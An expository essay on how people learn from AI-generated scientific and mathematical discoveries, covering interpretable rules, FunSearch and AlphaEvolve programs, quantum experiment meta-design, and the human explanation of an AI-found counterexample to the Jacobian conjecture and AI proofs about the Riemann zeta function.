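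Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* used probes on Evo 2 to estimate which biological functions each variant disrupts. A language model turned the estimates into written explanations. Another language model rated 154 of them, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2's estimates. An explanation could score well without being true or teaching a doctor anything, and Goodfire says the explanations still need expert review and experiments.

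### The pull towards familiar concepts

Researchers also tend to find what they already know. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) scored features by how well they matched known sites where proteins bind to DNA. A feature for something undiscovered would get a low score, just like a meaningless one. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses existing annotations during training, which makes features easier to interpret but probably less likely to reveal anything new. Of the 16,384 features that GPT-5 labelled, all but 271 fall into 11 familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Perhaps the model has learned little else, but a labeller that must choose a category will also put unfamiliar features into familiar ones.

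Matching known biology is still a sensible first test, because a method that missed well-established concepts would deserve little trust with new ones. But when researchers already have a concept and labelled examples, they may not need an autoencoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the 2025 benchmark AxBench, in which simpler methods outperformed autoencoders at detecting known concepts in language models and steering the models' output. *Position* concludes that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover things they did not know to look for.

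The Alzheimer's project only partly supports this advice. The researchers had already thought of fragment length, since they trained a probe for it, but they learned from the autoencoder how much it mattered. Similarly, the possible prophages are in new locations, but biologists already knew what prophages were. Both findings can be tested with existing methods. A feature that matches no existing concept would be a more important discovery if it were real, but biologists would first have to work out what to measure.

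## Discoveries delivered as readable rules and programs

Some systems express what they have learned as a rule, an equation or a short program that people can read, so nobody has to search their activations for it. King describes two early examples. Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford system, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra (measurements that help chemists identify molecules), and BACON rediscovered the forms of known scientific laws from numerical data. Such symbolic output meets Michie's strong criterion, but whether it also meets the ultra-strong one depends on what people learn from it.

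### A rule students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who already knew logic and the programming language Prolog. The students saw made-up chemistry facts and a few test results, and had to work out which pairs of substances were "exothermic". The hidden relation had the same structure as "grandparent". X is Y's grandparent if X is the father or mother of Y's father or mother. The chemistry relation also joined two links, each of which could be one of two kinds. A program called Metagol learned four rules from the examples, one for each combination.

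Twenty-two students first tried to find the relation themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The other 21 students in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task instead before reading the rules, and averaged 4.33.

The second group makes this a fair test of Michie's criterion, because its students had not practised on the first set of questions. The average of 1.76 excludes the student who found the rule and got full marks, but including that student raises it only to 2.0. The test may also have been easy because the students could see the rules while answering, as participants in the paper's other experiment could. If so, they needed only to apply the rules, not remember them.

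Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relations are hard to find from examples but easy to use once someone states them. That is encouraging for teaching, but the students were given a disguised version of a relation that people already understand, so the result doesn't show that a rule would work as well for a concept with no human equivalent. Their other experiment, with 78 students, suggests that familiarity matters. Students who could correctly name the relation that a program defined scored higher on questions about it. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Asking students to think of a name before the questions didn't help, so a correct name may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause.

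### When an explanation makes learners worse

Ai and colleagues found that a correct rule can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

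- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

The main comparison involved 58 online workers with middling scores on an initial test. All practised and saw the correct moves, but half also received explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. On the final test, the explanations made no difference to wins in one move. They improved scores on wins in two (p = 0.028), but on wins in three, the scores of people who had seen them fell (p = 0.005). Since the researchers compared three kinds of position, a stricter threshold of about 0.017 would be reasonable, and only the harmful effect meets it. Three earlier trials using ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect.

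Ai and colleagues explain the results with the two limits of their cognitive window. First, a rule must save the learner effort, and a rule for winning in one move saves none because players can see the win without help. Second, a rule must be short enough to learn. By their formula, each clause in MIPlain's rules multiplies the number of possibilities a learner must search by 32. The rule for winning in two moves has two clauses, which gives 1,024 possibilities, while the rule for winning in three has seven when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. People who learn only part of such a rule may play worse than if they had relied on their own judgement.

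The researchers estimated that the online workers could manage about two clauses, but based this on answers from the same experiment, so the window fits these results but did not predict them. The written answers also show that playing well and explaining are different skills. Even for wins in two, only 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had received explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not.

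A long rule may be easier to learn in parts. For *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, the same group taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance scale. People who learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort did better than people who learned in the opposite order. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. People who also saw explanations of machine-learned rules adapted their strategies more successfully.

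The 2025 sequel, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, was about finding one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. If any of eight parts could be faulty, a test that splits them into two groups of four always leaves four suspects, while a test that separates one part from the other seven usually leaves seven. A program learned this strategy, and language models wrote explanations of it. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 received these explanations, 42 received short ones written by experts and 40 received none. They then answered questions about circuits, water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three.

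Among the 56 people who had done well on their first circuit question, the short expert explanations did help with circuits, but the longer ones by language models did not. The researchers call this subgroup analysis exploratory, and it needs to be replicated. More worrying, language models acting as judges before the trial gave high scores to some explanations that made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. A learned rule faithfully explains a program that runs it, but a translation of the rule into ordinary language may not, so someone has to check the translation against the rule, as the researchers did here.

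### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Mathematicians have used readable programs found by AI systems to get results that the systems had not produced. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, combined a language model with an automatic scorer to search for programs that build large cap sets.

A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. Each point is a list of n digits, and each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. When n is 2, there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) make a cap set. These four points use only 0 and 1, so no three of them can have all different digits in any position. To form a line, the three would have to match in every position, which would make them the same point. Adding any fifth point completes a line. For example, (2,2) forms a line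 with (0,0) and (1,1).

The instruction "keep every point that has no 2" is a complete program that builds a cap set of 2ⁿ points for any number of digits n, and a reader can see why it works. But it does not always build the largest one. With four digits it gives 16 points, and the maximum is 20.

FunSearch improved programs by trial and selection:

1. A language model writes a short function that gives every point a priority.
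2. A fixed program goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a line.
3. The number of points it keeps becomes the function's score.
4. The language model sees some of the best functions so far and writes new versions of them.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024), Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that one of these programs built a cap set of 512 eight-digit points, beating the previous record of 496. A list of the points would have been enough to claim the record, since a computer can check every group of three. The programs were more useful for admissible sets, related objects that mathematicians use to build cap sets with very many digits. Reading one successful program, the researchers noticed that it treated 12 positions as four groups of three. The set it built stayed the same when they rotated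 the entries within any group.

Nobody had told FunSearch to use this symmetry. The researchers then restricted its search to sets with the same kind of symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities, and it found better sets in larger cases. A standard measure of how fast cap sets can grow is the factor by which their size multiplies with each extra digit in the long run. The simple rule above gives a factor of 2, and the new sets raised the best proven factor from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The gain is small, since the true value could be as high as about 2.756, but it clearly shows people building on a machine's discovery. The larger search also tested what the researchers had read in the program, because limiting the search to this symmetry would probably have made the results worse if the symmetry had been an accident of one set.

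### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, works on more kinds of program. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits it with better methods for multiplying matrices of complex numbers and a new lower bound on how many equal balls can touch a central one.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. One improvement was on the finite field Kakeya problem, which takes a grid that wraps around at its edges and asks how few of its points can contain a line in every direction. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours, according to their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve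 suits problems that ask for an object with a good numerical score, and the researchers do not present it as a general problem solver.

How much people can learn from AlphaEvolve's programs depends on what the programs do. Many search for a good mathematical object, often using different methods early and late in the search. Reading one may teach a mathematician how to search, but the object it finds can still be a list of numbers with no visible pattern. In other cases, AlphaEvolve turned its results for a few problem sizes into a formula for every size. A formula is easier to learn from because it shows how the object changes as the problem grows, and mathematicians can try to prove that it always works.

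### Code for a whole family of experiments

Physicists have made this kind of general program their main aim in designing quantum experiments. Photons, the particles of light, can be entangled, so that nobody can fully describe one without the others. A GHZ state, for example, combines two possibilities at once, one with all the photons in one mode and the other with all of them in another mode. Physicists can create such states by combining sources that emit photons in pairs. The number of possible arrangements grows so quickly with the number of photons that searching for each design separately soon takes too much computation.

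In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a Python program for a whole family of quantum states. Given a number N, the program returns the design for that member of the family. They call this meta-design and explain it with polygons. Someone could describe a seven-sided figure as seven equal lines with a left turn of about 51.4 degrees after each, while a program can repeat "draw a line, then turn left by 360/N degrees" N times. A person who reads the program can see that 51.4 comes from 360/7, instead of having to guess, and can draw a figure with any number of sides.

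Calculating which state a design produces is much easier than finding a design for a given state. The researchers therefore generated random programs, calculated the first three states each produced, and trained the model to work backwards from the states to the program. The model had about 133 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and learned from 56 million examples.

They then gave it the first three states of 20 families that interest physicists. For six families, it wrote a program that was also right for the next two members, the largest the researchers tested. Four of these families already had known solutions, and the solutions for the other two were new. One of the new programs makes states in which no two neighbouring particles are both "up", and the first three members combine 5, 8 and 13 arrangements of particles. Similar states occur in experiments with atoms,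 but nobody had known a general way to make them with photons. In the designs from both new programs, the researchers could point to a block of components that repeats as the number of photons grows.

For another six families, the program was right for the three states it was given and then departed from the intended pattern. Three examples don't determine how a pattern continues. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue to 8 by doubling, or to 7 by adding 1, then 2, then 3. The remaining eight programs failed within the first three states. For some of those families, no design may be possible with the components allowed.

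Even the six successes rest on only five simulated cases each and a visible pattern, which is strong evidence but not a proof for every N. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that nobody had built the new experiments in a laboratory by April 2026. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes the programs as "reusable rules" that researchers can apply to new problems. This is plausible, but Arlt and colleagues did not test whether physicists get better at designing other experiments by reading the programs.

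### Detectors that physicists had to decipher

The physicist Mario Krenn, who worked on meta-design, also helped develop an algorithm that designs detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space produced by violent events such as black hole mergers. The LIGO detectors in the United States send laser light up and down two four-kilometre arms and measure tiny differences between the arms. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, report designs that could increase the volume of space a detector can observe by up to 50 times, which corresponds to seeing about 3.7 times as far.

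Each design was a single solution, and the physicists had to work out for themselves why it was good. In a statement published by the German science news service idw, Krenn said that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". One design added a three-kilometre ring, in which light circulates before it leaves the detector. Rana Adhikari, one of the physicists, said he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had proposed it. After months of work, the team concluded that the ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025) quotes this account of the ring from Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

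The comparison with meta-design is not controlled, because a detector is harder to understand than a row of photon sources. Detectors also don't form an obvious series, the way polygons with more and more sides do. Arlt and colleagues expect their method to work for detectors too, but someone would first have to choose what N stands for, perhaps the laser's power or the frequency of the waves. Unlike a single blueprint, a program that covered the whole range of N could show when the ring is worth adding.

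### Readable programs without reasons

The detector blueprints showed every mirror and laser, but the physicists still needed months to find out what the ring was for. General programs can be puzzling in the same way. In one of the families where meta-design went wrong after three states, every design contained extra crystals that had no effect on the result, so a reader who assumed that each part had a purpose would have looked for theirs in vain.

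A construction can also leave half of a mathematical question unanswered. One of AlphaEvolve's 67 problems, taken from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement, and anyone can check that it obeys the conditions. But showing why 2,111 tiles are too few takes a separate argument about every possible arrangement. Similarly, a program that builds a cap set of 512 points is no evidence that 513 is impossible.

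Not knowing why a practical method works matters most when conditions change. FunSearch also found rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to choose a bin with more space. Suppose an item of size 3 arrives when one bin has room for 4 units and another has room for 7. The standard rule puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 1. FunSearch's rules may put it in the second, leaving two spaces of 4.

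The program specifies where each item goes but not why. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that small gaps are likely to stay empty. If so, the program may lose its advantage over the standard rule when many items of size 1 are coming, since those will fill the small gaps. Someone who had only the program could follow it perfectly without knowing that a change in the items had made it a poor choice.

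## The Jacobian conjecture counterexample and its explanation

In July 2026, an AI system found a formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Like FunSearch's packing rules, the formula was easy to check but came without an explanation. Mathematicians explained most of it within days, and new results soon followed that nobody could have seen from the formula alone.

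### Undoing a map

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another reverses it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y). The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map on lists of complex numbers is reversible near every point, then a single polynomial map reverses it everywhere.

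Mathematicians test whether a map is reversible near a point by calculating how fast each output changes with each input, arranging these rates in a square grid and taking the grid's determinant, called the Jacobian determinant. If it is not zero, the map is reversible near that point. The determinant is a polynomial in the inputs, and a polynomial that is never zero for complex inputs must be constant. Mathematicians therefore usually state the conjecture for maps whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant.

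The conjecture is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Functions that are not polynomials can be reversible near every point but not overall. The exponential function, for example, never has a slope of zero, yet it equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes an early polynomial example by Sergey Pinchuk, a map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place although its determinant is never zero. That determinant is not constant, so the map is not a counterexample to the conjecture.

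Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the problem in 1939. But Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, found that L. Kraus had published the same statement as a theorem in 1884, with a mistake in the last step of the proof. Kraus had not controlled the map's behavior at infinity, and the counterexample relies on this same gap.

### The announcement

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced the counterexample on X on 19 July 2026, which was already 20 July in Europe. The post, which Yates, in *Presenter's Friend*, quotes, began "hello there the Jacobian conjecture is false". It thanked Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. The remaining 216 characters gave a map F that turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

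F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, so F is reversible near every point. Finding two points that F maps to the same place is then enough to refute the conjecture. One is (0, 0, −1/4). Every term with an x or y is zero there, so F(0, 0, −1/4) = (−1/4, 0, 0).

The other is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2:

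- F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). No map can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three.

The determinant takes longer to work out by hand, but a computer can do it at once. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the whole argument in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. Their entry is dated 20 July, and others posted independent checks the same day, some in Lean. Ramos and colleagues also proved that counterexamples exist in every higher dimension, since it is enough to add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

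### Why the formula taught so little

Anyone who had made these checks knew that the conjecture was false, but not why or how to find another counterexample. Terence Tao described the problem in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. F has degree seven, so its rates of change have degree at most six. A three-by-three determinant multiplies them three at a time, so it could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 = 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must cancel.

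The number of cancellations is 1,329, not 1,299 as given in Tao's post. The map has three components and so up to 360 coefficients, but the post compares the cancellations with only the 120 coefficients of one polynomial of degree seven. With the corrected figures, there are still far more cancellations than coefficients to adjust, so a blind search looks hopeless.

But these figures make the formula look more surprising than it is. Its components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which lowers the numbers to 679 conditions and 239 coefficients. Each component also contains z only to the first power, and the map has a symmetry. Multiplying x by a number k while dividing y by k and z by k² multiplies F₃ by k and divides F₂ by k and F₁ by k². Only 16 terms fit these restrictions, and their coefficients have to meet at most 18 conditions. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen,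 uses the same symmetry to explain which terms appear in the formula. A mathematician who had guessed the right restrictions could have searched this much smaller space, but nobody had a reason to guess them.

### Multiplying two polynomials

Tao's explanation, posted on 21 July, starts with school algebra. Take a linear polynomial L = at + b and a quadratic polynomial Q = ct² + dt + e. Their product is a cubic:

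LQ = ac t³ + (ad + bc) t² + (ae + bd) t + be

Multiplication thus turns the five numbers a to e into four coefficients. Reversing it means factoring the cubic, which can usually be done in more than one way. If the cubic is the product of three different linear factors, any one of them can be L and the product of the other two is then Q, so three quite different pairs give the same cubic.

Each factorisation also has trivial variations, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes these with the resultant, a number that is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Here it is a²e − abd + b²c, which is a² times the value of Q at L's root. Doubling L and halving Q doubles the resultant, so requiring it to equal 1 leaves only one version of each factorisation.

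The same requirement makes multiplication reversible near every pair, because L's root is now never a root of Q. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it remains clear which of them belongs to L. Two different factorisations of the same cubic give L different roots, so the factorisations cannot be close together. Multiplication is therefore reversible near every pair even though different pairs can give the same cubic. The conjecture ruled out this combination, except that here the map is between four-dimensional spaces and the first of them is not ordinary space.

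To get down to three dimensions, Tao keeps only the cubics whose t² coefficient, ad + bc, is 1. Such a cubic has three free coefficients, so the outputs form ordinary three-dimensional space. The inputs are five numbers that satisfy two equations, and they seem much less likely to form such a space. They would do so only if three freely chosen numbers described every solution exactly once, with polynomials converting between the three numbers and the five in both directions.

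They do. When a is not zero, a, b and c can take any values, and the two equations determine d and e. When a is zero, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e are free. Tao shows that these two pieces fit together without a break. In the variables of Alpöge's formula, the result is:

a = x

b = 1 + xy

c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z

d = (1/2)(y + xz + 3xy² + x²yz)

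e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy)

F then only multiplies the two polynomials and outputs coefficients of the product, with F₁ = be, F₂ = 2(ae + bd) and F₃ = 2ac. The expression 1 + xy appears throughout the formula because it is the constant term of L.

The three points from the announcement are the three ways of factoring t² − 1/4, which counts as a cubic whose t³ coefficient is zero.

| Point | L | Q |
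|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | t² − 1/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | t − 1/2 | t + 1/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −t − 1/2 | −t + 1/2 |

A reader who has followed this far can produce new examples without searching. For example, factoring t² − 1 in the same three ways gives the points (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26), and F sends all three to (−1, 0, 0).

### Where the points go

For nonzero s, factoring t² − s² gives the three points (0, 0, −s²), (1/(2s), −3s, 26s²) and (−1/(2s), 3s, 26s²). As s approaches zero, the first point moves to the origin, while the x-coordinates of the other two grow without limit in magnitude. At s = 0, the cubic is t² and only one factorisation has a resultant of 1, so only the origin remains.

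Squaring, a more familiar map, sends both 2 and −2 to 4. As the target shrinks to zero, its two square roots meet at zero, where the slope is also zero. The points that F sends to the same image go to infinity instead of meeting, so F's Jacobian determinant can stay at −2.

Gao gives a second picture, due to David Speyer, that involves the same escape to infinity. Just as two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, three tangents to a certain cubic curve with a cusp pass through a typical point of the plane. The map that takes a position on a tangent line to the matching point of the plane is therefore three-to-one. Its Jacobian determinant is zero along the curve, where tangents merge. A change of variables cancels the zero and sends the merging points to infinity.

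### The last step

Tao could verify by calculation that this slice of the cubics works, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. Up to a change of variables, there are three kinds of slice, and the other two fail. It is easy to see why for the one that fixes the t³ coefficient at 1. There, ac = 1, so a is never zero. But in ordinary complex space every nonconstant polynomial is zero somewhere, so these inputs cannot form such a space.

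Remy van Dobben de Bruyn soon found a more geometric reason. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) treats all cubics as points of a three-dimensional space, in which the cubics with a triple root form a curve. Choosing a slice amounts to removing a plane from that space. The plane can cross the curve at three points, touch it at one point and cross it at another, or meet it at a single point, near which it follows the curve especially closely. The construction works only in the second case.

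A general theorem about removing two surfaces from certain spaces gives the reason. In this example, for each position of L's root, the surfaces normally cut the plane of possible quadratics in two different lines. The space left after removing the surfaces is ordinary three-dimensional space exactly when the two lines coincide for a single position of the root, which happens only if the removed plane touches the curve. This explains the choice of slice without calculating in coordinates, although the proof needs more algebraic geometry than Tao's.

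### Who explained it

Tao was not the first to see the geometry. Van Dobben de Bruyn credits it to a comment that Andy Jiang posted on X on 20 July. Jiang had also used AI to find it. Daniel Litt and Speyer posted about the example the same day, and Jake Levinson followed on 22 July. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui, 2026) instead credits Alpöge with the idea that the map takes a cubic with one root marked and forgets the mark.

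Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so AI contributed to the explanation as well as the discovery. But people could also explain the counterexample without AI, as van Dobben de Bruyn did.

None of these accounts is a faithful explanation of how Claude found the formula. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, found it "not at all clear" where the example came from. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he set out to find a counterexample by elementary steps, without AI. A former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out that F₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and no component of a reversible polynomial map can be factored. Van den Essen therefore started from a similar polynomial, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two others that would make the determinant constant.

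He made the simplest choice at every step and arrived at Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables. His route is short enough for a student to follow. But he chose the starting point after seeing the answer, so the route does not show that people would have found the map this way.

Anthropic has not published Claude's reasoning. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a web forum post by SonOfLilit, describes an attempt to reconstruct it. SonOfLilit showed the counterexample to one copy of Claude Fable and had it write and revise hints until a second copy could use them to find the counterexample. One hint was to look for a three-to-one map in three dimensions. The hints show one route the model can follow with help, but the copy that wrote them already knew the answer. Another forum user, j2kun, passed on a suggestion that Claude had adapted an older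 example by the mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this without the original conversation.

### What others have built

The clearest test of the explanation is whether it works where the formula fails. In arithmetic of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, Alpöge's map is useless because its determinant of −2 is equal to zero. Mathematicians had a separate version of the conjecture for such arithmetic. On 24 July, Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, refuted the version for characteristic 2 with a new map:

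(x, y, z) → (x + x²y, y + xz + x²yz, z + x²z²)

The map has Jacobian determinant 1 and sends (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) all to (0, 1, 0). The construction again multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, with the resultant and the t² coefficient fixed at 1. This is good evidence that the idea carries over to new problems, but weaker evidence of what people learned from Tao, since Huq-Kuruvilla does not cite the post and describes the paper as the result of a discussion with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

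Others extended the original result. According to Gao, A. Gallagher had a method a day after the announcement for making three-dimensional counterexamples in which a typical output comes from n points, for any chosen n of three or more. Gao generalised the tangent picture, found new maps in four and five dimensions, and proved that they are not the earlier examples with extra variables added. Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing, but Gao says the main idea was his own. Van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem also applies beyond this conjecture, to the general question of when a space is equivalent to ordinary space.

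### Two dimensions

The two-dimensional conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to Gao and to Mboya and colleagues. Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues mistakenly describe it as settled. T. T. Moh had verified it for maps of degree up to 100. *Some arithmetical aspects of the two dimensional Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) approaches the conjecture through equations in whole numbers.

Tao's construction does not carry over to two dimensions, so any counterexample there must come from a different construction. The two-dimensional version would multiply two linear polynomials, at + b and ct + d, with their resultant ad − bc fixed at 1. Up to a change of variables, a slice then fixes either ac at a non-zero value or ad + bc at any value. In the first case, a is never zero. In the second, ad and bc are both fixed and differ by 1, so they cannot both be zero, and either a or b is never zero.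 The inputs therefore cannot form ordinary two-dimensional space, for the same reason that fixing the t³ coefficient failed in three dimensions.

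## The Riemann proofs: checked by computer, only partly understood

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of two famous statements about prime numbers. These proofs took more work to understand than the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which fit in a social media post, so mathematicians could start explaining it the same day. Most AI proofs are far longer than that.

### Five stages of solving a problem

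Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the work of solving a mathematical problem into five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies that it is correct.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. Other mathematicians accept it, which includes digesting it and using it in their own work.
5. The result gets its definitive form, in which textbooks state it in its natural generality and give the best proof instead of the first one.

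Tao gets to this list by asking what would go wrong with a shorter one. If mathematicians aimed only for as many solutions as possible, they would get a lot of wrong ones. If they also required the solutions to be verified, they could still end up with a correct proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted an AI system for it.

AI and proof checkers speed up the early stages much more than the later ones, and Tao warns that proofs will pile up at every step. People will have more proofs than they can verify, more verified proofs than readable accounts of them, more readable papers than volunteer referees can handle, and more published results than anyone can work into textbooks. He calls this "proof indigestion", and it had already begun when he wrote in August 2026. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs,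 many of which no expert had offered to check and vouch for. Some of the people who submitted these proofs said they were not qualified to judge them.

Researchers also have a reason to stop once a proof has been checked. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running report on AI and mathematics, a new preprint server called Hexagon has responded by requiring contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand and how much of it an AI system wrote.

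Tao argues that a proof can be too well written. When people write up a proof, they tend to show which parts they found hard. They may apologise for a step, prove a small lemma with unusual care or change notation halfway through. Tao calls this "natural friction", and readers can use it to see where to slow down. AI-generated proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new idea, and further polishing can make every step look equally easy. Tao learned a lot from struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, and he reproduces a page on which he scribbled his frustration as a young man. This is one expert's experience, but researchers could test the idea by giving students either a polished or a rough version of the same proof and then asking them to prove a related theorem.

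### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from a sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to all other complex numbers except 1. Its zeros are the values of s for which ζ(s) = 0. Some are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and all the others have a real part between 0 and 1. The positions of these other zeros determine how closely the primes follow their average distribution.

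The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the much weaker claim that their real parts never exceed some fixed number below 1. No one had been able to prove even this. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that mathematicians had excluded zeros from a region next to the line where the real part is 1, but that this region gets narrower as the imaginary part grows, so zeros could still have come arbitrarily close to that line.

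OpenAI's proof excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below 10²⁴, which is about 1.8 × 10²². If no zero has a real part above 7/8, the formula's error is at most around 10²¹, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. If all the real parts are 1/2, the error is only around 10¹². Before OpenAI's proof, nobody could guarantee that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than x raised to some fixed power less than 1.

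The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that carry information about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... The paper came with a Lean formalisation that covered both the zeta function and the L-functions.

### How experts unpacked it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and had found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

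The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered. Both were among the number theorists who worked through it, which probably made the job much easier. In Schut and colleagues' terms, the ingredients were already in H, the set of things humans know, and the machine added the way to combine them. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, so the combination was not obvious even to people who knew the ingredients well.

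The end of such an argument is fairly easy to follow. 1/ζ becomes infinite wherever ζ is zero. The proof bounds a sum closely tied to 1/ζ, taken up to some limit X. If this sum grows no faster than X raised to some fixed power less than 1, then 1/ζ stays finite in a strip of fixed width next to the line where the real part is 1, so ζ has no zeros there.

*Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) is a shorter proof and shows that the sum grows no faster than roughly X to the power 599/600. Its strip is far thinner than OpenAI's, but the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that some strip exists. The author had the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version of the proof, and the author then improved it.

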